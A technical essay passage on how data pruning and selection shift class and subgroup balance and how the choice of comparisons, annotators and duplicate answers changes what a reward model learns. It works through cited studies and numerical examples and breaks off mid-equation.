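*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of pruning scores on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Every method except random pruning made the classes less equal in size, whether it discarded the easiest images or the hardest. This happened because almost every image in some classes scores low, so a single cut-off for the whole dataset removes most of those classes. To limit this, the team guaranteed each class at least half the images it would have kept if every class were pruned by the same proportion. If a selector keeps 40% of the data, for example, every class keeps at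 least 20% of its images.

When the team kept 80% of the images, accuracy on individual classes hardly changed, apart from a very small loss on the classes where the model was already least accurate. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) describes a more favourable result from Pote and colleagues (2023). They kept the 80 to 90% of examples on which a briefly trained model was most wrong, and accuracy on the weakest classes improved.

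Pruning more of the data can do much more damage. Vysogorets and colleagues tested a selector called Dynamic Uncertainty, which keeps the images on which the model's confidence fluctuates most during a trial run. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it had arguably the best average accuracy of the methods they compared. But when it kept 10% of the images, it removed some classes completely. It pruned the classes that were already difficult most heavily.

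### Two classes on a line

A simple example from *DRoP* shows how class sizes affect errors. Each example is a number. The easy class follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_0=-1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0=0.5$, and the hard class one with mean $\mu_1=1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1=1$. The model chooses a threshold $t$ and assigns everything above it to the hard class. The error rates are

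$$E_0(t)=\Phi\Big(\frac{\mu_0-t}{\sigma_0}\Big),\qquad E_1(t)=\Phi\Big(\frac{t-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}\Big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With equally large classes, the threshold with the fewest mistakes overall is $-0.17$. The easy class then has an error rate of 4.8% and the hard class 12.1%.

The highest error rate is as low as possible when the two rates are equal. This happens at $t=-1/3$, where each class's mean is 1.33 of its own standard deviations away and both error rates are 9.1%. Training will choose this threshold only if moving it slightly either way would add as many mistakes on one class as it removed on the other. At equal distances in standard deviations, the height of a bell curve is proportional to $1/\sigma$, so the class sizes must satisfy

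$$\frac{N_0}{\sigma_0}=\frac{N_1}{\sigma_1},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{N_0}{N_1}=\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}=\frac12.$$

A developer who starts with 200 examples of each class and can keep 200 in total should therefore keep about 67 random examples from the easy class and 133 from the hard class. The average error rate rises slightly, from 8.5% to 9.1%.

Now suppose a selector instead discards the most typical examples, those within 0.46 of their class's mean. This also removes half the data, but it removes 64% of the easy class, which is tightly bunched, and only 36% of the hard class. The remaining 71 easy and 129 hard examples are close to the ideal mixture, yet the threshold stays at $-0.17$ and the hard class still has an error rate of 12.1%.

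The threshold doesn't move because the selector removed nothing near it. A typical easy example at $-1$ is on the correct side of every plausible threshold, so discarding it doesn't change the number of errors at any of them. If the developer keeps the same number of examples from each class, 71 and 129, but picks them at random, some of the easy examples near the threshold are removed too. The threshold then moves to $-0.31$, and the error rates become 8.3% and 9.5%. A selector can therefore keep more of the hard class without helping it, if the easy examples it removes had no influence on the threshold.

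Real images don't follow such simple curves, so Vysogorets and colleagues set each class's quota by its error rate in a trial run. A class with a 40% error rate keeps twice as large a fraction of its images as a class with a 20% error rate. The table shows the results of pruning half of CIFAR-100. The "hardest" images are those with the highest GraNd scores, which estimate how strongly an image would change the model during training.

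| Training data | Average accuracy | Accuracy on worst class |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 70.0% | 35.8% |
| Random half | 64.8% | 30.1% |
| Hardest half | 58.5% | 31.7% |
| Random images within error-based quotas | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Hardest images within error-based quotas | 55.9% | 30.1% |

Each class had only about 50 test pictures, so differences of a few points mean little. The 15-point gain from adding quotas to random selection is harder to dismiss, and random selection with quotas also beat training on all the images. The same quotas did not help the worst class when the selector filled them with the hardest images, much as the example on the line would suggest. The quotas deliberately made the classes unequal in size.

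Tsai, Zheng and Prakash (2025) write in *Class-Proportional Coreset Selection for Difficulty-Separable Data* that most selection methods implicitly treat all classes as equally difficult, and show that this assumption fails in fields such as detecting attacks on computer networks.

### Small groups within a class

Class quotas don't protect a small group inside a class, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Dharmasiri and colleagues studied such groups in ten datasets and measured each group's share of the data and the resulting accuracy.

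For the shares, they used a bias level, which is a misleading feature's frequency in a class divided by its frequency in the whole dataset. If half of all pictures show water but 95% of waterbird pictures do, the level is 0.95 divided by 0.5, or 1.9. With two equally common backgrounds, the maximum is 2, which means every picture in the class has the misleading background.

Selecting by distance hardly changed the groups' shares. One of the scores was Sorscher and colleagues' distance from the nearest cluster centre, so keeping the highest scores selects for novelty. On a set of car pictures in which a nearby object is the misleading feature, 10% samples had levels of 1.92 to 1.93 whether the team kept the closest images, the farthest or those in between, and a random sample had 1.92. On Waterbirds the levels ranged from 1.89 to 2.00, compared with 1.87 for a random sample. On the more realistic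 datasets, distance was barely better than chance at picking out the exceptions, and by the covariance formula a score unrelated to a group leaves that group's share unchanged.

Selecting by difficulty had a larger effect. On the car pictures, keeping the examples that a trained model got most wrong lowered the level to 1.54, while keeping the easiest raised it to 2.0 and removed nearly all the exceptions.

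Accuracy did not reliably rise and fall with the groups' shares. The table gives accuracy on the worst group when the team kept 40% of the data, for Waterbirds and two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. Models decide whether online comments are toxic in CivilComments and whether one sentence follows from another in MultiNLI.

| Examples kept | Waterbirds | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
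| Random | 58.2% | 77.4% | 60.5% |
| Random, with groups as equal as possible | 83.3% | 72.0% | 57.6% |
| Hardest | 74.6% | 63.0% | 46.0% |
| Farthest from cluster centre | 50.9% | 77.8% | 55.2% |

On Waterbirds, keeping the hardest examples greatly helped the worst group, but on both text datasets it lowered that group's accuracy by more than 14 points. Even equalising the groups with perfect labels lowered accuracy slightly on the text datasets. The distance rule did worse than random selection for the worst group on seven of the ten datasets, though some of the differences were tiny. On this evidence, the main danger of a novelty rule is that it can keep examples that teach the model less about small groups, even when it doesn't reduce those groups' shares of the data.

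The hardest examples probably do badly in small selections because they include errors as well as informative exceptions. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that leaving out the hardest 3% improved accuracy on the worst group in several of the smallest selections, even though it made the groups less equal. Sorscher and colleagues explained in 2022 that hard examples add detail that easy ones lack when there is plenty of data, but with little data a model needs easy examples to learn the basics first. Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend preferring hard examples only when the selection is large enough for the model's average accuracy to match that of random selection.

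Another option is to remove the small number of training examples that drive a model's failures on minority groups, as Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) do in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*. They point out that balancing groups requires group labels for the training data and can discard a large part of it.

These experiments used classifiers, and the groups were mostly combinations of an object and a background. A dialect or a second language may stand out more clearly in an embedding than an unusual background does, so selecting data by distance could change those groups' shares more.

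### Filters for text quality

Many text-quality filters do nearly the opposite of novelty filters and keep text that resembles a chosen reference collection. OpenAI's 2020 filter for GPT-3 was a classifier that separated books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web text.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter scores each text by its estimated probability of being high quality. It gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better educated areas, though each effect was modest. The average score was one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher.

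The team's regression predicts that a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 12 points higher than one in a wholly rural county where 20% do, if the urban school also had four times as many students and homes near it cost four times as much. But all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Topic had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by five points. Scoring text this way can indirectly favour some places if people there write about different topics or in a different style.

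The scores were also only weakly related to other kinds of quality. The filter did not separate reliable news sites from unreliable ones. On 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for second-language speakers, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored well above essays about travelling in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience.

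These figures describe one filter for bulk web text. Developers now often use a language model to judge quality, as Meta did for Llama 3, and its biases may differ. At least the bias toward longer text seems to have lasted. Doubling the length of an opinion piece raised its score by nine points in 2022, and the quality selector that Zeng and colleagues tested in 2026 also favoured long answers.

A question in Shetland dialect would probably score high for novelty and low for quality, so a novelty selector could offset some or all of the loss from a quality filter. When filters run one after another, a group's selection ratios multiply. If the quality filter has a ratio of 0.5 and the novelty selector has a ratio of 1.5, dialect speakers end up with 75% of their original share. If the novelty ratio were 2, they would regain their full share, but the surviving questions would be the ones closest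 to standard English.

### Applying this to preference data

FairDeDup's descriptions would work poorly on prompts, because a prompt seldom reveals who wrote it, while a photograph usually shows something about the person in it. A request for a soup recipe typed by an elderly woman is no closer to the description "an elderly woman" than the same request typed by anyone else.

A developer could still repeat the labelled test on a sample of users who agree to describe themselves, but the sample would have to be large. If a selector keeps 500 of 1,000 labelled prompts at random, the share from a group that wrote a third of them will typically rise or fall by about 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the shift Slyman and colleagues found for gender. With 50,000 labelled prompts, this chance variation falls to about 0.2 points.

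Error-based quotas are also harder to justify for comparisons. In CIFAR-100, where each picture has one correct label, a high error rate usually means that the model has more to learn, but among comparisons it can mean that people disagree. Suppose 90% of annotators choose the same answer on one set of comparisons, while another set splits them 60 to 40. Even a perfect reward model would mispredict 10% of the individual choices in the first set and 40% in the second. Error-based quotas would keep four times as large a fraction of the second set, though more data could not bring its error rate below 40%.

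More pictures of waterbirds on land can help a model recognise them without making it worse at recognising other birds. But if two groups of people want different answers to the same prompt, and the model gives everyone the same one, a larger share of the data for one group helps it at the other's expense. Similarly, for the two classes on the line, lowering the hard class's error rate by 3.0 points meant raising the easy class's by 4.3. A developer who applies the worst-off standard, judging a model by the group it serves least well, would favour that trade, while one who counts only total mistakes would reject it.

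## Learned preference: when a changed mixture changes the model

If everyone judges two answers the same way, it matters little whose judgements a selector keeps. Suppose every annotator prefers a list of practical steps to a list of mottoes with probability 0.9, a true score gap of $\ln 9$, or 2.20. The reward model's estimate of this gap will typically be off by about 0.11 with 1,000 comparisons and 0.33 with 100. Keeping fewer comparisons makes the estimate less precise, but doesn't pull it towards a different preference.

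More generally, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that if a single annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, standard reward learning converges on that annotator's true scores as the comparisons of each pair accumulate. The same holds for a group of annotators with identical preferences. Zhao and Jun study this case, so they can treat the choice of pairs purely as a way to use fewer labels.

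However, the selector must choose before it has the judgements. Dropping 15 of the 30 dissenting comparisons in the earlier example raised the gap from 0.85 to 1.54. The gap would have risen by the same amount if all 100 annotators had the same 70% probability of preferring the majority's choice and the dissent was due to chance.

The model must also be able to represent the shared preference. Suppose people like longer answers up to about 300 words and shorter ones after that, but a crude reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. The model learns that longer is better if the selector keeps mostly pairs of short answers, and that shorter is better if it keeps mostly pairs of long ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a reward model that multiplies each of a language model's internal numbers by a fixed coefficient and adds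 up the results, which is nearly as rigid. Developers often train the whole network instead, which makes this problem less likely.

### Two groups and one score

Now suppose people differ. Answer X is short and answer Y is long. Of the people judging them, 80% prefer X with probability 0.9 and 20% prefer X with probability 0.1. If the comparisons match the population, X wins

$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$$

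of them, and the learned gap is $\ln(0.74/0.26)\approx1.05$. Nobody actually has that gap. It is 2.20 for the majority and −2.20 for the minority, and the reward model has settled on a compromise that depends on their shares.

| Minority's share of comparisons | X's win rate | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 21% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.42 | −0.32 |

If a minority supplies 20% of the comparisons, a selector must be four times as likely to keep a minority comparison as a majority one to raise that share to 50%, and six times as likely to raise it to 60%. The filter that balanced three clusters favoured its smallest cluster by 90 to 1, so ratios like these are possible. The deduplication test on labelled photographs changed a group's chance of being kept by only 3 to 5%, which is about enough to move a minority from 20% to 21%.

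Reinforcement learning then turns the gap into behaviour. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, give the formula for the best policy under the usual penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. For two answers it implies

$$\frac{\pi(X)}{\pi(Y)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(X)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y)}\;e^{\,\text{gap}/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the fine-tuned model was equally likely to write either answer and $\tau$ is 0.1. A gap of 1.05 makes X about 35,000 times as likely as Y. A gap of 1.00 still makes it more than 20,000 times as likely, so no user would notice the difference. But a gap of −0.32 makes Y 25 times as likely as X, and most people now get the answer they don't want.

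Small changes in weight therefore matter mainly where opinion is almost evenly split. If the minority made up 49% of the original comparisons, a selector only 5% more likely to keep theirs than the majority's would reverse the result.

This arithmetic applies only if the selector changes who judges the answers. If a developer assigns prompts to annotators at random, choosing unusual prompts does not change the mixture of judges. The mixture changes when people judge answers to their own prompts, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, or when different annotators handle different languages. For the arithmetic to apply, the model must also carry a preference from one prompt to another, for example by learning that short answers are better in general.

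The two groups need not be demographic. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared the labels of three language models with people's labels on four datasets. The amount of disagreement among people about an item was a better predictor of the models' agreement with them than the annotators' demographic groups were. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which grouping annotators by a single attribute, such as age, did not improve predictions of their labels. The 2026 paper finds that combinations of attributes do help substantially. A developer who balances a dataset by age alone could easily fail to balance the groups that actually disagree.

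### When the prompt reveals the group

Suppose everyone in the minority has saved a setting that asks for detail, and the model sees it with each prompt. A flexible model can then learn a gap of −2.20 for prompts with the setting and 2.20 for prompts without it. Raising the minority from 20% to 60% of the data makes the estimate for the minority more precise and the estimate for the majority less precise, but each group still gets the answer it prefers.

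*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an even simpler case. Two types of user are equally common and prefer opposite answers, and each user values the preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. A model that treats everyone alike achieves an average value of 0.5 however it mixes the answers, while a model that can tell the types apart can give each user the preferred answer and achieve 1.

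They also tested the idea on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. For each group, they divided the average rating achieved by the best single policy for that group by the average achieved by the trained policy, so 1 means no loss. The ratio for the worst-served group was 1.28 with a method that ignored groups and 1.08 with one that used them. Choosing among four coffees is very different from answering open-ended questions, but the ratings came from real people who disagreed.

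Most cues in a prompt are weaker than a saved setting. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of the minority's prompts and 10% of the majority's. In the original pool, 60% of the prompts with the phrase come from the minority, so the model learns a gap of −0.32 for those prompts and 1.52 for prompts without the phrase. If a selector raises the minority to half of the data, the gaps become −1.30 and 0.64. This time neither gap changes sign, so members of the minority who don't use the phrase get the majority's answer with either mixture.

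### Decided and undecided users

Where one score has to serve everybody, a natural target is the average of people's individual scores. Standard reward learning can miss it even when every group has its proper share of the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out what it finds instead. They describe each user $u$ by a list of numbers $b_u$, which records how much that user values each feature of an answer. If the differences between paired answers follow a bell curve, the learned list is proportional to

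$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[w_u\,b_u\big],\qquad w_u=\text{the average of }p_u(1-p_u)\text{ over the pairs shown},$$

where $p_u$ is the chance that user $u$ picks the first answer.

A user with a score gap of 0 has $p_u=0.5$, so the pair contributes $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ to the average. With a gap of 3, $p_u$ is 0.953 and the contribution is only 0.045. The contribution shrinks because the logistic curve flattens at the ends. Raising a gap from 0 to 1 makes a choice 23 percentage points more likely, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only three points, so the data contain little information about how strong a clear preference is.

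In one of the paper's examples, 70% of people slightly prefer answer A, with a gap of 1, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a gap of 10. The average gap is 2.3 in favour of B, but A wins 51% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher. It would do so however strongly the 30% preferred B.

A user's weight falls roughly in inverse proportion to the strength of their preferences, so the product of the two levels off instead of shrinking to zero. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that users with very strong preferences are ignored in the limit. In the example, the 30% still cast 30% of the votes, and only the strength of their preferences is lost.

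Because the weight is an average over the pairs shown, a selector that changes the pairs should change the weights. Suppose one user is undecided about tone and has a gap of 3 on pairs that differ in detail, while another is undecided about detail and has a gap of 3 on pairs that differ in tone. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, both users have a weight of 0.15. If a selector fills 90% of the data with pairs that differ in tone, the first user's weight rises to 0.23 and the second's falls to 0.07. The paper does not prove this step, which is inferred from the formula. It is also approximate, because a selector may distort the bell curve that the formula assumes.

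Some selectors use almost the same quantity. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) samples pairs in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated chance that a person picks the first answer. A pair that splits people evenly gets 2.8 times as many comparisons as one that splits them 90 to 10. The rule samples evenly split pairs at the same rate whether users have no preference, so that each user's weight on the pair is 0.25, or form two firmly opposed camps with gaps of 3 and −3, so that each user's weight is 0.045.

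Du and colleagues more directly support the idea that choosing pairs changes what a reward model learns, though in their case the disagreement is between people and a language model acting as judge. Suppose the judge overrates long answers by ten percentage points on programming questions and underrates them by ten on everyday ones. In an even mixture, the errors cancel. If a selector makes 80% of the pairs programming questions, the judge overrates long answers by six points on average. The earlier covariance formula gives this shift, with the judge's error as the attribute.

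They propose choosing pairs that help separate human preferences from the judge's errors. They tested this method with 17 judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. The method reduced the estimated harm to the resulting policy by 29% on average, compared with a similar design that ignored the judge's errors when choosing pairs. The experiment assumes a single set of human scores, so it doesn't show what happens when people disagree with each other.

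Aouad and colleagues propose a different remedy, the sign estimator. It replaces the usual loss with one that counts how often the learned scores favour the answer the annotator chose. If people's scores are spread symmetrically around the average, the answer that wins more than half of its comparisons also has the higher average score, so counting is enough to identify it.

To test the sign estimator, the team used 200 simulated people based on long interviews with real ones, and had GPT-4o-mini estimate each one's preference within 43,834 pairs of answers. Standard reward learning disagreed with the average preference on about 12% of pairs, compared with 8% for the sign estimator. That is a useful gain for a small change of method, but the simulated people may disagree with each other in tidier ways than real people do.

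The sign estimator would not help in the example of the 70% and the 30%. The scores there aren't symmetric, and A wins 51% of the comparisons, so the estimator also picks A. It doesn't protect the 80% who prefer short answers from a selector either, because its answer also flips once the minority accounts for more than half of the comparisons.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average score once two annotators differ, even with unlimited comparisons in exactly the right proportions. For any algorithm and any size of error, there are two annotators whose average scores the algorithm misses by more than that amount.

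The proof uses two populations that produce identical data. The figures below come from putting one convenient value into their formulas.

| | First half chooses B | Second half chooses B | Everyone together | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.69 |
| Population 2 | 99.9% | 33.4% | 66.7% | 3.11 |

An algorithm given only the choices must return the same answer for both populations, so it is wrong by at least 1.2 for one of them. The difference grows without limit as the first half of population 2 becomes more decided, with the second half adjusted slightly to keep the total at 66.7%.

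The theorem's algorithm has no record of who made each choice, but a developer who keeps one could fit each annotator separately. Procaccia and colleagues also note earlier work showing that the problem can become solvable when people compare enough different answers. And a wrong average doesn't always lead to a wrong choice, since B has the higher average in both populations here.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that a developer can at least limit the damage. It puts everyone's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and compares the average that a method achieves with the best possible average. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. If people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, this method always achieves at least 1/2.34 of the best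 possible average.

Standard reward learning has no such protection, because its result depends on which pairs people compare. A simplified version of one of the paper's constructions uses three answers. For 90% of people, C scores 5, A scores 1 and B scores 0. For the other 10%, B scores 5 and the others score 0. When people compare A with B, A wins 66% of the time. Against C, however, A wins only 6.6% of the time, while B wins 10.5% because the 10% strongly prefer it. The reward model therefore scores B half a point above A if nearly all the comparisons involve C, but scores A higher if all three pairs are equally common.

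The people and their proportions are the same in both cases, and only the choice of pairs differs. The order of A and B matters if the model seldom writes anything like C, because training can then do little except choose between A and B. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

Nash learning's guarantee holds however the developer samples pairs of responses, provided every pair has some chance of appearing. But it assumes that the people comparing the responses are a random sample of users. If a selector triples a minority's share of those people, the guarantee applies to the altered population instead of the actual users.

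Choosing pairs cleverly can't remove the underlying limit either. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if each user gives one comparison, and nothing observable about users helps predict their preferences, no algorithm can guarantee a better worst-case ratio, even if it chooses each pair based on all earlier answers.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used simulated labels that all followed one scoring rule in its main experiments. When the methods were tested on real labels from a crowd of annotators, none predicted the labels well, and none did better with active selection than with random selection. The paper suggests that the annotators' preferences may have fallen into several clusters, but it doesn't test that explanation.

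### Weights in a large network

Everything so far assumes that a trained model reflects the proportions in its data. The main reason to doubt this is the finding, described earlier, that unequal weights have little lasting effect on large networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 17 different weightings and took a majority vote over nine runs of each. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave the same label to a test picture. Among single runs with the same weighting but different random starting values, the average was 78%, so changing the weights affected the labels no more than changing the starting values did.

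Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) offer a theory for the result in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*: the effect of weights fades as training continues if the network can fit every training example correctly. If that applied to reward models, it might not matter much whether a minority supplied 20% or 60% of the comparisons.

But training usually stops long before the effect fades. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise sentences with the same meaning. Developers usually give BERT three or four passes through the data, but the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. A common penalty on large parameters also preserved some of the effect. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) similarly concludes that weights can still affect how well a model generalises when training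 runs for a limited number of steps.

Disagreement between annotators does less to keep the weights relevant than one might expect, because developers often collect only one comparison per prompt, and a large network can memorise each one. When Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of their pictures, the network could still fit every label, and the weights still made little difference.

Discarding data differs from giving it less weight. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the pictures of one animal, the trained networks named the other animal more often, even for pictures of neither animal and for random noise. Reducing the weight of the larger class by the same factor did not restore the balance.

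This result suggests that a developer who selects aggressively may not be able to repair the proportions afterwards by reweighting the data. But it comes from image classification with two classes, and a reward model trained for one or two passes may respond to weights much better.

### Correcting for selection

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, designed weights specifically for this repair. Active learning picks unusual examples on purpose, so the average loss on them is a biased estimate of the average over the pool. Dividing by the chance of selection, as survey statisticians do, is harder here because that chance keeps changing as the selector removes examples from the pool. If the selector takes $M$ examples from a pool of $N$, and its $m$-th pick had probability $q$ at that moment, their weight is

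$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q}-1\right).$$

Suppose the selector takes 100 prompts out of 1,000. The first prompt it picks gets a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be picked as under a random draw, and 1.90 if it was half as likely. Under random selection, every weight is 1.

These weights depend only on the selector's probabilities. A developer who records those probabilities doesn't need to know who wrote a prompt or which group they belong to, because the weights correct the average for every attribute, including unmeasured ones. This is an advantage over adjusting a dataset by topic or age afterwards, but the correction only returns the data to the proportions of the pool, which may itself be unrepresentative.

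As with survey weights, the correction works only if every example has some chance of being selected, so it fails for farthest-first and other rules that always take the top-scoring example. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making a share of the picks at random. If that share is 10%, a prompt that the rule would never choose gets a weight of about 9 when it is picked first, so a few of these random picks can dominate the estimate.

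The weights worked as intended in linear regression, where fitting a straight line closer to some points can move it further from others. Models trained with them needed only a few labels to come close to the line fitted to the whole pool. In small image-recognition networks of about 80,000 parameters, the weights also removed the bias, but the trained networks were no better and sometimes slightly worse.

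Farquhar and colleagues explain this by a second bias in the opposite direction. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes the training loss too low, while selecting hard examples makes it too high. The two errors partly cancel, so correcting only one leaves the other with nothing to offset it. The researchers therefore recommend the correction mainly for models that overfit little and for very unbalanced data.

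They tested accuracy on pictures that each have one right answer. A developer can't infer from a small loss of accuracy on that test whether the weights would restore the preferences of the 80% who like short answers. The weights should do so if the reward model can't memorise the individual comparisons. When the minority supplies 60% of the data, weighting its comparisons by 1/3 and the majority's by 2 brings X's win rate back to 0.74.

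The case for using the weights in testing is stronger, because a finished model can no longer overfit. Suppose the minority supplies 60% of a developer's training comparisons, so the reward model favours Y. On test comparisons chosen by the same selector, the model predicts 58% of choices correctly, which could look like an ordinary result on a contested question. Weighting the test comparisons to match the pool's proportions lowers the figure to 26%.

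A developer can also set the mixture explicitly. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* describes a 2022 method called Jury Learning, which predicts how individual annotators would label an item and then samples a panel of those annotators. The developer decides how many seats each group has, regardless of the group's share of the training data.

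## Answers: duplicates and missing options in comparisons

People can judge only the answers they are shown, so a developer's choice of which answers to compare shapes the reward model even if the prompts and annotators stay the same. Seeking variety is easier to defend for answers than for prompts. Near-copies of a prompt may come from many different users, who lose influence when those prompts are removed, whereas removing a second copy of an answer takes influence from no one. Variety also matters because people can't choose an answer that appears in no comparison, even if many of them would have preferred it.

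### Average win rates and the Borda count

Suppose 100 people rank three answers to the same prompt. The order is A, B, C for 35 of them, B, A, C for 25, B, C, A for 15, and C, A, B for the other 25. A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. An answer's average win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the answers it faces. This rate is 0.60 for A, 0.575 for B, and 0.325 for C.

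The Borda count, a voting rule, gives the same order. With three answers, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. A gets 120 points, B gets 115 and C gets 65. Each total is 200 times the answer's average win rate.

Standard reward learning follows this order too. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved this for comparisons that depend on facts the model cannot observe, such as who is judging. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof. It assumes that the reward model can give each of the $m$ answers any score and that every pair has equal weight in the loss. Training then adjusts the scores until, for every answer $y$,

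$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z}P(y\succ z).$$

The left-hand side is the average win rate that the scores predict, and the right-hand side is the average win rate in the data. Both sides count an answer as beating itself half the time, which changes the averages slightly but not their order. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so a higher average win rate always means a higher score. In the example, A scores 0.07 points above B.

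A reward model that has to score every answer with one formula can depart from this order. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about models that only add up weighted features of an answer. Such a model can rank one answer below another even if every annotator prefers the lower-ranked one.

### The effect of a copy

If we now add an exact copy of C to the set, people split evenly between C and its copy, and judge the copy against A and B exactly as they judged C.

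| Answer | Average win rate before | Average win rate with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.575 | 0.633 |
| C | 0.325 | 0.383 |

B now leads A, though nobody's preferences have changed. B beats C more often than A does, and adding a copy of C means those wins are counted twice. In the Borda count, the 15 people who rank B first, then C, then A now have two answers between B and A instead of one, so each places B three points above A instead of two. Those 15 extra points turn A's lead of five into a deficit of ten.

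The reward model's scores change in the same way, from a lead of 0.07 for A to a lead of 0.11 for B. With the even starting odds and the penalty of 0.1 from the earlier example, reinforcement learning would make A twice as likely as B without the copy in the data, and B almost three times as likely as A with it.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward learning has this weakness using a population whose preferences run in a circle: most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The weakness can also occur without a circle. In the example above, 60% of people prefer A to each of its rivals, yet adding a copy of the least popular answer still displaces A. Someone who wanted B to win could exploit this by adding paraphrases of an answer that B beats easily.

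A clone is an answer so close to another that annotators value the two almost equally. Clones may differ in wording, order or length, so they are harder to find than exact copies. Halpern and colleagues expect clones to be common because a language model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas. The number of versions of each idea that annotators see then depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the answers, and is weak evidence of what people want.

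Some methods avoid the problem in this example. If a developer takes a majority vote on each pair and ranks answers by the number of pairs they win, A stays on top, but a 51% win counts as much as a 99% win. Nash learning, described earlier, also chooses A with or without the copy. Exact copies never affect it, but approximate copies can. If a near-copy of C beats C 50.1% of the time and does as well as C against every other answer, it can take over C's entire share of the mixture of answers that Nash learning produces.

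### Repeated judgements are different

Another person's judgement of the same answers adds an opinion, which a second copy of an answer does not do. If another 100 people compare B with C, the developer learns something from their choices that the first 100 people could not provide, whether the developer treats those choices as evidence or as votes.

A deduplication rule that compares only text would not detect this difference. All 200 records of the comparison between B and C contain the same prompt and the same two answers. If the rule keeps only one record, it replaces a 75% preference with a single choice, which has a one in four chance of being the minority choice. A developer should instead merge the copies of an answer and keep every judgement about them. If 37 of 50 people prefer B to C, and 38 of another 50 prefer B to C's copy, the merged record is 75 out of 100 for B.

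Extra judgements can still distort the scores if some pairs get more of them than others, because standard reward learning depends on how often each pair appears. With 100 judgements each for A against B and A against C, but 200 for B against C, the reward model gives A and B exactly the same score, so A loses its lead even though all three percentages are unchanged. Calculating each pair's win rate first and then weighting the pairs equally, as Procaccia and colleagues do in their theory, fixes this, because the extra judgements then make the 75% more precise without giving it more weight.

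### Weighting answers by the space around them

Merging works for exact copies, but merging approximate copies requires a similarity threshold. Any threshold creates a sudden jump, because a tiny difference in similarity can determine whether an answer counts in full or not at all.

Procaccia and colleagues avoid the jump by giving each answer a weight. They treat possible answers as points in an embedding space, and an answer's weight $w(y)$ is the share of that space closer to it than to any other answer in the set. In their example, the space is a square with answers at three corners. The answer at the middle corner has a weight of 0.25, and the other two have 0.375 each. Adding a near-copy a tenth of a side away from one of the outer answers gives that pair a combined weight of 0.42 and leaves the others with 0.34 and 0.24. Most of the near-copy's weight comes from the answer it resembles.

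The weights then enter the reward model's loss,

$$L_w=-\sum_{y\neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

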